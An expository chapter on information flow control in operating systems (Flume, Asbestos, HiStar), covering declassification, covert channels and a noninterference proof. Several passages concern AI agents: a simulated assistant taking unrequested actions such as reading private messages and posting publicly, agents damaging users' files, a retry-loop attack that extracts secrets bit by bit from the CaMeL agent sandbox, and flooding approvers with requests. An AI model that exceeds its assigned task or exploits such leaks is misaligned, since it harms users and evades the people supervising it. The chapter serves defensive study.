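Krohn and colleagues left the Apache web server and the Python interpreter unchanged. They wrote a trusted launcher in about 1,000 lines of C++, which also acts as the release program. They changed about 1,000 of MoinMoin's 91,000 lines, in the login procedure, access control lists and file handling.

When Bob requests a page, Apache starts the launcher, which uses the string from his browser to obtain his privileges. The launcher starts a fresh MoinMoin process with Bob's tag in its secrecy label but without the right to remove it. MoinMoin produces the HTML, sends it to the launcher through a pipe and exits. The launcher forwards the HTML to Bob through Apache. If Bob wants to edit a page, MoinMoin also receives a privilege required to overwrite his files.

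The launcher also protects against plug-ins. By default, it starts MoinMoin with an integrity tag that only the files of the base distribution have. If MoinMoin drops the tag to load a plug-in, the launcher can no longer receive MoinMoin's output, so a reader never sees a page that the plug-in might have altered. Users can still allow a given vendor's plug-ins on particular pages.

Three of the five known ways to bypass MoinMoin's access checks affected the version that Krohn and colleagues started from. One was in a feature they had disabled. They had copied the other two into the new system without noticing, and they confirmed that the faulty code still misbehaved but no longer exposed private pages. They also found an undocumented flaw. In the original wiki, a user named Bob could learn that a secret page called "ReasonsToFireBob" existed because his attempt to create a page with that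 name would fail. Under Flume's rules on file names, the wiki would not work until they removed this leak.

Two blocked bugs are only a small test. The design is stronger evidence, because the same labels contain any other bug in MoinMoin, including bugs in code not yet written. Krohn (2008) points out in *Information flow control for secure web sites* that the trusted parts need to change only when the security policy changes, so programmers can add features to the wiki without auditing the launcher again.

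The protection made the wiki noticeably slower.

| Measurement | Original MoinMoin | MoinMoin on Flume | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page reads per second | 33.2 | 18.8 | −43% |
| Page writes per second | 16.9 | 11.1 | −34% |
| Time for one read | 117 ms | 156 ms | +33% |
| Time for one write | 237 ms | 278 ms | +17% |

Most of the delay came from redirecting system calls. The monitor handled 753 of them for each page read, largely because Python was searching for its modules. Opening an existing file took 110 microseconds instead of 3, and calls to open and look up files accounted for 28 of the 39 extra milliseconds per read. A version inside the kernel would avoid much of this delay.

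### Label creep

Any process can add an export-protection tag, but few can remove one, so secrecy labels tend to grow, which is called label creep. A process that reads Bob's page and then Alice's keeps the label {a,b} even if it immediately discards Alice's text, because Flume cannot determine what remains in the process's memory. If the wiki were a single long-running process that served everyone, its label would contain a hundred tags after it had read pages from a hundred users, and it could not send Bob even his own page without the consent of all hundred users.

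The main remedy is to divide the work among processes that each handle little data. On Flume, MoinMoin starts a new process for every request, and the accumulated label disappears when the process exits. Krohn and colleagues report that labels contained fewer than five tags in practice.

The launcher also chooses labels to suit the request. To show a page, it gives MoinMoin the tags of the user and of every group whose pages that user may read. With all those tags in its label, MoinMoin could not save a page that has only one group's tag, so for an edit the launcher gives it only the tag of the directory that contains the page.

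Starting a process for every request takes time. In benchmarks on MoinMoin's site, the wiki was ten times as fast when it kept running between requests. Krohn and colleagues suggest keeping one Python process alive for each combination of labels and privileges in use and sending each request to the matching process. This would recover some of the speed without mixing users' data, but they had not built it.

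Dividing the work does not help when one result depends on everyone's data. MoinMoin's hit counters and search index stopped working on Flume because they use shared files. A process that has read Bob's page cannot update a counter that the public can see. Flume should block this update, because even a counter reveals that someone viewed the page, and an index could reveal the words on it. Krohn and colleagues left these features out for lack of time. To restore them, someone would have to write a release program for each and decide how much it may reveal.

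### How programmers get labels wrong

Flume enforces whatever labels a program sets, so a programmer who sets the wrong ones gets the wrong policy. Efstathopoulos and Kohler (2008) found that such mistakes are hard to fix because the policy is scattered across many parts of the application. They also found that an ordinary bug can look exactly like an attempt to break the rules, so the system cannot safely report to the developer what happened.

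*DIFC Programs by Automatic Instrumentation* (Harris, Jha and Reps, 2010) illustrates the problem with the Apache web server, which handles each incoming connection in a separate worker process. The aim is to stop a compromised worker from passing one customer's data to another worker. The server can create a new tag for each worker and put it in the worker's label without giving the worker any privilege over it. Two workers then have the labels {t₁} and {t₂}. Neither label is a subset of the other, so neither worker can send to the other.

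A programmer can easily make the mistake of creating the tag once, before the loop that starts the workers, so that all the workers share it and can communicate freely. Another easy mistake is to create a separate tag for each worker but change nothing else. The workers then can't reply to their customers, and Flume drops the replies without an error message. The working version adds two small proxies for each worker, one for incoming data and one for replies. The reply proxy adds the worker's tag to its own label to read the reply, then removes the tag and forwards the reply to the customer.

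Harris and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin wrote a tool, SWIM, that generates this label code automatically. Its user supplies a C program without label code, a list of flows that must not happen and a list of flows that must succeed. For each point in the program, SWIM treats four sets as unknowns: the secrecy label, the privileges to add tags, the privileges to remove tags, and the tags created there. If execution can pass from point X to point Y, Flume's rules require that

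label(Y) ⊆ label(X) ∪ add(Y) and label(Y) ⊇ label(X) − remove(Y).

The two lists add more conditions. If A must be able to send to B, every tag in A's label must also be in B's. If A must not reach B, A's label must contain a tag that B's lacks and that only approved intermediaries can remove. SWIM also determines whether a line that creates a tag gives two processes the same tag or different ones, which catches the mistake of creating the tag before the loop. It then passes the conditions to a standard constraint solver and turns the solution into calls to Flume. If no solution exists, it reports a minimal set of conflicting conditions and the part of the program they came from.

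Harris and colleagues tried SWIM on modules of Apache, the Flume wiki and the ClamAV virus scanner, and on the OpenVPN network client. It took between 0.1 and 7.9 seconds, and took longest on OpenVPN, which has 98,262 lines. For the wiki, they deleted the handwritten label code, and SWIM produced similar code. On Apache, SWIM first found no solution, because the server connects each customer directly to a worker and no choice of labels could both isolate the workers and let them reply. It succeeded after they added the proxies by hand.

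SWIM can miss a solution that exists, for example when processes running the same code need tags from different places in the program. Harris and colleagues prove that any labels it does find satisfy the lists. But the lists for Apache name the proxies as approved intermediaries, so the proof does not cover what the proxies forward.

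## Writing exceptions: declassification and endorsement

Almost every useful system has to declassify some secret data, as the login program does. Most also need endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted. A server does this when it acts on a form that a stranger filled in. In Flume, a process declassifies Bob's data by using b− to remove his tag, and endorses data by using v+ to add an integrity tag. Labels don't restrict what passes through such an exception, so the system's security depends on the few programs that hold these privileges.

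### Describing each release

The first step is to list every release that the application needs. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sorted the policies that researchers had proposed by four questions: what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. For the wiki, with the meeting scheduler and a public count of page views added, the list might look like this:

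| Release | What | Who controls it | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's page to Bob | the page as HTML | Bob, by logging in | launcher | during his session |
| Meeting times to Alice | times when both are free | Bob | scheduler | once, when he starts it |
| Views to the public | a number from 0 to 1,023 | Bob | counter program | once a day |

The programmer puts the code for each release in the smallest possible program, gives that program only the privilege it needs, and has someone else review it. Flume doesn't track data inside a process, so the reviewer has to read the whole program, not just the line that removes the tag.

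A policy that limits what a program may release can still allow a leak if it doesn't restrict who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop whose policy lets it record up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The policy doesn't restrict who chooses the digits, so an attacker who asks for different ones each time can collect a 16-digit number in four purchases. Whether a release is safe can also depend on what has already been released. If a message is encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message), the program may safely publish either the pad or the encrypted message, but not both.

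A definition called delimited release makes "what" precise by adapting the two-run test for noninterference. The programmer lists the expressions that the program may release. If two runs have the same public inputs, and every listed expression has the same value at the start of both, their public outputs must match. If the only listed expression is the average of Alice's and Carol's salaries, then salaries of 30 and 50 must produce the same output as salaries of 40 and 40. A program that overwrites Carol's salary with Alice's and then publishes the "average" fails, because it prints 30 in one run and 40 in the other.

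Delimited release doesn't account for how hard it is to work out a secret from a released value. If the list of permitted releases includes a password's hash (a scrambled form that is hard to reverse), and no two passwords have the same hash, the program can print the password itself and still satisfy delimited release.

In *Information Flow in a Distributed Security Setting*, Almeida Matos and Cederquist (2019) ask a further question about programs that move between machines: "in which context?" They separate the releases a program declares from those its current host allows. The same separation suits plug-ins, whose declarations should be treated only as requests.

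### Robust declassification

Suppose Bob wants to publish a summary of his page that a trusted tool has written. The release program asks the wiki process for a file name, opens that file, removes Bob's tag and publishes the contents. A malicious plug-in can send the name of Bob's diary instead, and the release program, working as written, will publish the diary.

Robust declassification rules this out by requiring that an attacker who interferes with the program learn no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line violation:

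p := u × s

Here p is public, s is secret, and the attacker can change u, which starts at 0. An attacker who only watches sees 0 whatever the value of s, but one who sets u to 1 sees s.

To prevent such attacks, the release program must take both the data and the decision to release it from trusted sources. In the example, the programmer can write the file name into the release program or have Bob choose it through the trusted launcher. On Flume, the release program can also run with the integrity tag v but without v+. Flume then blocks messages to it from any ordinary process that lacks v, including a wiki process that has loaded an unvetted plug-in.

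Robust declassification does not limit how much a program releases. A program that prints Bob's whole diary on every run satisfies it, because an attacker learns nothing more by interfering. The programmer still has to specify what the program may release.

### Endorsement and nonmalleable information flow

A login screen has to accept untrusted input, because the password guess may come from a stranger. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) applies the rule strictly, so a password check on an untrusted guess cannot affect the rest of the program. The program has to endorse the guess for the check to be useful.

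Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, give an example of how endorsement can go wrong. A programmer gives a password guess the same secrecy label as the stored password, which looks cautious but allows malicious code to copy the password into the guess. The password checker then endorses the guess, finds that it matches and logs in an attacker who never knew the password.

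Their second example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, run by an auctioneer whom both trust:

1. Alice submits a bid with a label that lets neither bidder read it alone.
2. Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one", with the same secrecy label. He cannot see the number, but the labels permit the calculation.
3. The auctioneer endorses both bids and then reveals them. Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

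The auctioneer mistakenly endorsed a bid that could depend on data its bidder could not read. To prevent this, Cecchetti and colleagues propose transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever supplied it could also read it. In the auction, labelling each bid as its bidder's secret makes step 2 illegal, because Alice's secret may not flow into Bob's bid. The password guess likewise needs a label that lets the guesser read it.

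Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where an attacker can turn a malleable encrypted message into a related one without reading it. Cecchetti's test for both kinds of exception is that everyone who can influence the data must also be able to read it.

The wiki's output fails this test. The plug-in's author can influence it but isn't allowed to read Bob's page, so the output is both secret and untrusted. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that in their programming language such data can never become public or trusted. If Bob wants to publish a summary, the release program should compute it itself rather than pass on one that the wiki wrote. Otherwise, the designer should accept a leak and limit its size.

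Kanniwadi and Myers also justify concentrating review on the exceptions. They give a machine-checked proof that any attack on a program that passes their type checker is equivalent to one that interacts only with the program's declassification and endorsement statements. The proof covers a small model language, so it does not transfer directly to a wiki in Python. Their definition of nonmalleability also depends only on what the program does. By contrast, the 2017 definition counts endorsements as events, so it rejects the faulty auction even if the auction is changed to always return 0, when cheating can no longer have any effect.

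*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a narrow exception of this kind for AI agents. When a language model proposes a file path, trusted code puts the path in a standard form, checks it against a trusted snapshot and approves it for one particular use. The paper calls this code a declassifier, although it endorses the path. The model's longer explanations remain untrusted.

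### Bounding a release in bits

Suppose Bob approves eight files for publication and lets the wiki choose one. Each file is safe to publish, but a malicious plug-in can choose based on what it has read in his diary. Since 8 = 2³, its choice can reveal up to 3 bits of the diary. In general, a release with k possible results visible to the recipient carries at most log₂ k bits.

| Release | Possible results | Most it can carry |
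|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice among 8 files | 8 | 3 bits |
| A view count from 0 to 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 100 yes/no answers | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

Quantitative information flow is the study of such measures. One way to interpret the bound is that seeing one of k possible results can multiply an attacker's average chance of guessing the secret by at most k. For example, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. After trying one PIN and seeing whether it works, the attacker has on average a 1 in 5,000 chance of naming the right one, which is double the original chance and the maximum for two possible results.

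The count of possible results must include everything the recipient can observe. A program that may answer yes, answer no or stay silent has three possible results and can reveal almost 1.6 bits, and the timing of its answer may reveal more. The bound is a maximum, so a program may reveal less. For example, a plug-in can send out 10 bits of Bob's diary every day if the wiki supplies the view count, but if the trusted launcher counts the requests itself, the same number reveals only how often people visited.

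Small releases add up. A page of 4,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 32,000 bits. A plug-in that gives one yes/no answer per second can leak the whole page in under nine hours. A limit of 100 answers a day extends this to 320 days. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found this problem in CaMeL, a system that restricts data flow in AI agents. Whether CaMeL blocks an action can depend on a secret, so the outcome reveals one bit. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary retry loop that its labels do not cover, so an attacker can repeat the attempt and extract the whole secret bit by bit.

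If a release program can only choose from a fixed list, a reviewer can easily bound how much information it releases by counting the entries. Doing this for an arbitrary program is much harder. Sabelfeld and Sands call policies that set such bounds notoriously hard to enforce, especially when the program contains loops.

A bound in bits also doesn't account for what the bits mean. The MoinMoin flaw let Bob learn only one bit, whether a page called "ReasonsToFireBob" existed. One bit of influence from untrusted data can also be too much if it decides whether a payment goes ahead. FIDES, another system for AI agents, has an optional rule that lets through values from small sets, such as yes or no. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether such a value was a harmless exception or a real leak.

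### Approval by a person

Many systems require the user's approval before they send a message or delete a file. Approving the release of secret data declassifies it, as a release program would, and approving an action based on untrusted text endorses that action. Approval is useful when no fixed rule can describe the acceptable cases, but it is only as reliable as the user's judgement.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested that judgement on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40%. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Thirty allowed an unrequested call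 to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, so the 40% is not purely a rate of mistakes. The participants also had no real money or data at stake.

Asking less often did not help in this study. Another 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because Yan later recruited extra people only for this group.

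Experienced users have trouble with prompts too. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. The study only covered cases where damage occurred, so it doesn't show how often approval fails.

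According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on one line. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. A better prompt would state which data will leave and who will receive it. Trusted code should write this description, since an attacker who controls the wording can influence the release. The approval should cover only what the person saw. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for AI agents that ties each release to one sender, one destination and one exact payload, and lets the sender use it only once.

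Limiting the number of prompts gives partial protection against an attacker who keeps asking. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks that flooded an artificial approver with requests. The attacks always succeeded without limits and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The approver was a model of human error, so these rates may not match those for real people.

Even a careful person cannot detect a hidden code. If a plug-in can word a summary in eight equally natural ways, its choice can pass 3 bits of Bob's diary to anyone who knows the code, and Bob will see only an ordinary summary. Approval is therefore safer for short releases in a fixed format than for free text from an untrusted program.

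## Checking the design for leaks: Krohn and Tromer's proof

Declassifiers are programs that someone has chosen to trust to release data. A system's own label rules can also leak data, even without a declassifier. This happened in Asbestos, a research operating system that Krohn helped build before Flume. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but together they let an untrusted program send out secrets quickly. At the 2009 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Krohn and Tromer explained the leak and proved that a mathematical model of Flume has none like it. They describe this as the first formal noninterference argument for a real operating system with decentralised labels.

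### How automatic labels leak

In 2005, Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues presented Asbestos as a system for web servers that keep each user's data separate, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*. When an Asbestos process receives a message, the kernel automatically adds the sender's secrecy tags to the receiver's label. The kernel can then track which processes have received a secret, even if the programs don't cooperate. Labels that gain tags this way are sometimes called floating labels.

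Suppose a malicious plug-in runs in process p, which has read Bob's page and has the label {b}. Its accomplice q has an empty label and can write to the network. Neither has any privilege over b. The plug-in wants to give q the two bits 01 without changing q's label, because q could not publish anything once it had b. Krohn and Tromer describe how the two can do it:

1. q starts two helper processes, q₁ and q₂, with empty labels. It also writes down 00 as its first guess at the secret.
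2. For each secret bit that is 0, p sends a message to the matching helper. The first bit is 0, so p sends to q₁, and the kernel raises q₁'s label to {b}. The second bit is 1, so p sends nothing to q₂.
3. Each helper waits for a fixed time. If it has heard nothing by then, it sends a 1 to q, which corrects the matching bit of its guess.

| Helper | Secret bit | Message from p | Label at the timeout | Message to q |
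|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 0 | yes | {b} | none |
| q₂ | 1 | none | {} | "1" |

At the end q holds 01, and its label is still empty. The only message q received came from a helper that had received no messages from p. The leak has the same form as Fenton's program with the variables a, b and c, except that p skips sending a message instead of skipping an assignment. Denning warned in 1976 that adjusting labels during a run could leak information in this way.

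With n helpers, the same steps carry n bits in each timeout period. If q can start 1,000 helpers and the timeout is one second, a page of 4,000 characters (32,000 bits) leaks in 32 seconds.

The Asbestos developers already knew about the channel. In their version, two helpers send regular "heartbeat" messages to an untainted process, and the tainted process signals a bit by contaminating one helper or the other, which stops that helper's heartbeats from arriving. Efstathopoulos and colleagues considered such channels inherent in any system that checks changing labels while programs run, and suggested slowing them by limiting how many processes a program may create. They also expected event processes, which let one process keep a separate, isolated state for each user, to help somewhat by reducing the number of things running at once. Krohn and Tromer disagree, arguing that Asbestos can create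 event processes so fast that the channel carries kilobits per second, though they don't report a measurement.

An Asbestos application's one defence is the receive label, a second label on each process that limits the tags it will accept. Raising that limit requires privilege. If the helpers' receive labels exclude b, p's message never reaches them and they all send a 1 whatever the secret is. The Asbestos web server used receive labels this way for most of its processes. The attack therefore works only where an application lets labels rise automatically, but Asbestos was designed partly to allow that.

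Other systems have the same weakness. IX, a version of Unix from Bell Laboratories, calculates labels as programs run so that every output is classified as highly as the inputs behind it (McIlroy and Reeds, *The IX Multilevel-Secure UNIX System*, 1992). LOMAC similarly lowers a process's integrity label when the process reads less trusted data. The idea goes back to the ADEPT-50 system of the late 1960s. Krohn and Tromer add that tools that track taint through unmodified programs are also vulnerable, because they have to infer label changes without information from the program.

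Flume blocks the attack by requiring each process to raise its own label before it can receive secret data. Helper q₁ has to decide whether to add b to its label before it knows whether p will send anything. If it adds b, it can receive messages from p but can no longer write to q. If it leaves its label empty, it can still write to q, but no message from p will reach it. In both cases, what q₁ sends to q cannot depend on what p sent.

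Flume took this rule from HiStar. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues noted in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* that third parties can detect Asbestos's automatic label changes, so in HiStar each thread raises its own label with an explicit system call.

### Flume as a set of communicating machines

Stopping one attack does not rule out others, so Krohn and Tromer wrote a model of Flume in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation that C. A. R. Hoare developed for machines that run side by side and sometimes act together. A CSP process is any such machine, not necessarily a running program. Hoare's introductory example is a vending machine:

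VMS = in25 → choc → VMS

The machine accepts a quarter, drops a chocolate and starts again. Accepting the quarter and dropping the chocolate are events, and a trace is a sequence of events the machine can go through, such as ⟨in25, choc, in25⟩. Machines exchange data over channels. c!v sends the value v on channel c, and c?x receives a value from c and calls it x. Neither event happens until both sides are ready.

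An observer can notice when a machine refuses an event, but traces don't record this. For example, one machine might offer a customer the choice of chocolate or ice cream, while another secretly picks one and offers only that. Both have the same traces, since each can dispense either item, but the second may refuse a customer who asks for chocolate. CSP therefore also records refusals, the sets of events that a machine may turn down after a given trace. A machine's stable failures are all the pairs of a trace and a set of events that the machine may refuse after that trace, once it has settled. For an operating system, refusals show whether the kernel would be ready for a program's next call.

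The model divides each running program into a user half and a kernel half. The user half may do anything, but it can communicate with the rest of the system only through system calls to the kernel half, which follows fixed rules.

| Part of the model | What it does |
|---|---|
| User half, Uᵢ | runs program i, which may be malicious |
| Kernel half, i:K | stores the program's labels and privileges, and handles its system calls |
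| Switch | carries messages from one kernel half to another |
| Tag manager | creates tags and keeps the set of shared privileges |
| Process manager | starts new processes and gives them numbers |

The kernel half's state consists of its secrecy label S, its integrity label I and the set O of privileges that it holds itself. Each system call is a rule for moving to another state. If the program gives up a set of privileges X, for example, the rule is

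K(S, I, O) = s?(drop_caps, X) → K(S, I, O − X).

Other calls create a tag, change a label, start a process (`fork`), and send or receive a message. Sending uses most of the model:

1. The user half asks to send message m to process j, perhaps with some privileges.
2. Its kernel half asks the tag manager for D, the set of tags for which the process has dual privilege. It then calculates the lowest secrecy label S − D and the highest integrity label I ∪ D that the process could adopt. It also removes any privileges that the process doesn't hold from the message.
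3. The switch takes the message and passes it on to j's kernel half.
4. That kernel half finds its own dual privileges and applies Flume's message rule. If the labels match, it puts the message in a queue. Otherwise it throws the message away.
5. Program j takes the message from the queue when it next asks for one, and gains any privileges that came with it.

The sender never finds out whether the message arrived. Otherwise p could signal bits of Bob's page to a public process by accepting some of that process's messages and making others fail, as it could through an ordinary pipe. For the same reason, Asbestos's `send` call may report success for a message that the kernel drops.

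The switch is always ready to accept another message and hands each delivery to a separate process, so a slow or dead receiver cannot block a sender. Krohn and Tromer did this to prevent deadlock, but it also prevents the sender from observing the receiver's behaviour.

CSP can hide events, which still occur but can't be seen from outside the machine. The model hides everything inside the kernel, leaving only the programs and their system calls visible. Krohn and Tromer compare this to what an ordinary Unix user sees when tracing the system calls of their own processes. The proof depends on hiding the kernel's internals, because a public process that could watch the tag manager would see it respond to a secret process. Some experimental kernels do expose their internal state to programs for speed.

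### Noninterference with a declassifier

For any export-protection tag b, such as Bob's, a visible event is high if it comes from a process with b in its secrecy label, and low otherwise. Every visible event can be classified this way because each system call in the model includes the caller's current labels and privileges. LO is the set of low events, and tr↾LO is what remains of a trace tr after deleting everything not in LO. SYS/tr is the whole system after it has gone through tr, and SF stands for stable failures.

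Krohn and Tromer start from a definition by Ryan and Schneider. The system satisfies noninterference if, for all its traces tr and tr′,

tr↾LO = tr′↾LO implies SF(SYS/tr)↾LO = SF(SYS/tr′)↾LO.

Noninterference requires that if two histories look the same to low (public) processes, then after either one the system must be able to perform and refuse the same low actions. For example, no public process may be able to tell whether the wiki process forked, read Bob's page, sent a hundred messages or did nothing.

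This definition is too strict for Flume, because Bob's release program exists to pass on what the wiki produces. Earlier definitions with declassifiers sorted all events into three separate groups, high, low and declassifying. That doesn't suit Flume, where a process can move between any two of these groups while it runs, by changing its labels or by gaining or dropping privileges. Krohn and Tromer therefore decide separately whether a process is high and whether it is a declassifier. It is high if b is in its secrecy label, and a declassifier if it holds b−, whatever its label.

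Let MID be the set of events that involve a process holding b−. The new condition is that, for all traces tr and tr′,

tr↾(LO ∪ MID) = tr′↾(LO ∪ MID) implies SF(SYS/tr)↾(LO − MID) = SF(SYS/tr′)↾(LO − MID).

The two histories can now differ only in what high processes without b− did. After either history, the system must look the same to low processes without b−. An unprivileged high process can therefore influence an unprivileged low one only through a declassifier. This is a form of intransitive noninterference, and if no process holds b−, it is the same as the first definition.

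The condition doesn't limit what a declassifier releases, so the methods for limiting releases are still necessary. When the release program receives HTML from the wiki, the receipt is a MID event that includes the text. The definition compares only histories in which the release program received the same text, so it is satisfied even if that text contains an encoded copy of Bob's diary.

### How process numbers leak

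The model leaves open how the kernel picks the number of a new process or tag. A part called CHOOSE returns any number not yet used. The obvious implementation, counting upwards as Linux does with process numbers, leaks information. Suppose a public process forks and gets a child numbered 100. The plug-in then forks five times, using 101 to 105. When the public process forks again, it gets 106 and can work out that the plug-in sent a 5.

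Giving secret and public processes separate counters would stop that attack but not a second one. The plug-in signals a 1 by creating a new tag and sharing the right to add it, and a 0 by creating nothing. Its accomplice guesses what the new tag would be and tries to add it to its own label. If the request succeeds, the tag exists and the bit is 1.

Flume's code already used random numbers from a very large set, which makes guessing them impractical. Asbestos and HiStar get a similar effect by encrypting a 61-bit counter, which also hides how many numbers the kernel has given out.

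Krohn and Tromer found that random numbers still violate the definition. Two histories that differ only in whether the wiki process has forked and received the child number j look identical to a public process. The kernel could later give j to a public process only in the history without the fork, because each number is used once. A low event is therefore possible after one history but not after the other.

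Nobody could send a useful message this way, because the receiver would have to notice that one number out of an enormous set never appears. Any shared supply of numbers still fails the definition, because the definition covers every possible outcome, however unlikely.

The remedy is to give each combination of labels and privileges its own supply. When it starts, the kernel picks a random function g that never gives the same output for two different inputs. To create a number for a process with labels S and I and privileges O, it calculates

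g(s(S), s(I), s(O), x),

where s turns each label or set of privileges into a number of its own, and x is a value that the kernel has not used before. A high process has b in S and a low process does not, so their inputs to g always differ and they can never compete for the same number. The function is random and secret, so nobody can predict its outputs either.

The two requirements determine how long the numbers must be. Suppose the system will perform at most 2^β operations in its lifetime, and the acceptable chance of failure is 2^−ε. Each of the four inputs to g is then β bits long. Krohn and Tromer use α for the length of the output in bits.

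- To keep the supplies separate, g needs at least as many outputs as inputs, so 2^α ≥ 2^(4β), or α ≥ 4β.
- After 2^β calls, more than half of the 2^α outputs are still unused. A guess at the next one succeeds with probability at most 2^−(α−1), so α − 1 ≥ ε, or α ≥ ε + 1.

Krohn and Tromer suggest β = 80 and ε = 100, which gives

α ≥ max(ε + 1, 4β) = max(101, 320) = 320 bits.

Nearly all of the tags' length serves to keep the supplies separate. It also protects well against guessing, since even if an attacker made 2^80 guesses while 2^80 tags existed, the chance of guessing any of them would be about 2^−160.

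No computer could store a truly random function with 2^320 inputs, and 320-bit tags are awkward to handle, so Krohn and Tromer suggest using a message authentication code in practice, a hash calculated with a secret key. The kernel picks a key k when it starts and uses M_k(S, I, O, x) as the new number, where x is a counter. Two different inputs might produce the same number, but an attacker should be unable to find such a pair, or to predict any output without the key. The guarantee then also depends on the strength of the hash.

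### The theorem and its proof

Krohn and Tromer prove that for any ε, CHOOSE can be implemented so that, for every export-protection tag and every set of user programs, the model satisfies noninterference with declassification with probability at least 1 − 2^−ε. The chance of failure is at most 2^−ε, or 2^−100 with the suggested value of ε. The paper misprints this chance as 1 − 2^−ε in the sentence after the theorem. The theorem covers malicious programs, since the user halves may do anything.

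The proof is by induction on the number of events in a trace that are low or involve a declassifier. When the system starts, only one process is running, its secrecy label is empty, and every other kernel half is waiting to be started, so the first event cannot be high. A trace with no low or declassifier events must therefore be empty, which leaves nothing to compare.

In the inductive step, we assume that the result holds for traces with k − 1 such events and consider two matching traces with k. Each consists of some earlier events, then its last low or declassifying event l, then a run h of high events by processes without b−. The event l is the same in both because the traces match, and the earlier parts look the same to low processes by assumption. We still have to prove that the high events in h don't affect what low processes can do next.

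For each system call that l might be, Krohn and Tromer ask how the later high events could affect its result.

| Low process's call | What high events might affect | Why they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Create a tag, or fork | which numbers are left | high and low processes have separate supplies |
| Change a label | which privileges everyone shares | only a correct guess at a future tag would matter |
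| Read own labels or privileges | the stored values | only the process's own calls change them |
| Send a message | the result of the call | it depends only on the sender's own privileges |
| Receive a message | what is in the queue | the kernel discards the high message first |

The last row depends on Flume's message rule. Suppose a high process with label S′ sends to a low process with label S, and neither holds b−. That privilege isn't shared either, so b is in neither process's dual-privilege set, D′ or D. Then b is in S′ − D′ but not in S ∪ D, and the rule

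S′ − D′ ⊆ S ∪ D

fails. The receiver's kernel half makes this check before it puts anything in the queue, so a high process can't even fill up the queue to keep other messages out.

Changing a label is the only case where the proof relies on probability. The low process asks for its new label before the high events happen. A high process could change the answer only by later creating and sharing a tag that was already in the request. The low process would have had to guess that tag in advance, and the probability of guessing it is at most 2^−ε.

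Declassifiers need a few more cases. If the release program sends something to a public process, it does so in both traces, and later high events cannot change what the public process receives. If the message includes b−, the receiver becomes a declassifier and the definition no longer protects it. If a declassifier drops b−, the definition then treats it like any other unprivileged process.

The same argument works for integrity with high and low swapped. For an integrity-protection tag, such as the "vetted" tag v, events from processes that have v count as low, and events from all other processes count as high. Unvetted processes therefore cannot affect vetted ones except through a process that may endorse data.

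### From the model to a running system

Krohn and Tromer wrote the proof by hand, case by case, and left out a few cases they considered similar. They left a computer-checkable version to later work, along with an implementation proved to match the model. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an ordinary bug in Flume's code or in the Linux kernel underneath it. The code also differed from the model in at least one known way, since it used plain random numbers without separate supplies.

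The model omits much of what a web server uses. The model's system calls deal with labels, messages and processes, and Krohn and Tromer treat a file as a kind of passive process. There are no separate calls for Flume's permanent registry of privileges or its rules for directories and file names, although the "ReasonsToFireBob" bug shows that file names can leak information. The model also leaves out the processor, memory, caches, disks and network. Zeldovich and colleagues call the ability to use up a machine's memory "at best a glaring covert channel", and a proof about this model cannot establish whether Flume has that channel.

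Even code that faithfully implements a secure design might leak. This is called the refinement paradox. A refinement makes some of the choices that a design left open. In CSP, Q refines P if every stable failure of Q is also one of P. Those choices can introduce a leak, as with the earlier program that may print 0, 1 or a secret bit. Similarly, CHOOSE may return any unused number, so an implementation that counts upwards is correct but leaks.

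Gavin Lowe responded to the paradox by requiring that a design and all its refinements satisfy noninterference. Flume's model, as written, cannot meet that standard because of CHOOSE. Krohn and Tromer instead examined each choice the model leaves open and asked which ways of making it are safe.

| Choice left open | What their argument covers |
|---|---|
| Numbers for tags and processes | the random function g, and in practice the keyed hash |
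| What user programs do | anything, if they communicate only through system calls |
| The order in which processes run | any order, if every process eventually runs and none can measure time |
| When the clock ticks | a conjecture, without a proof |

The first row requires the programmer to use a safe method. The second is the most useful for containing untrusted software because it requires no knowledge of the plug-in's code. However, its condition is hard to meet on real hardware, where programs also share caches and disks.

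Flume still differs from Asbestos and IX, whose leak is part of the interface itself. Even a bug-free implementation of either system would have that leak, whereas Flume's interface at least permits an implementation without one.

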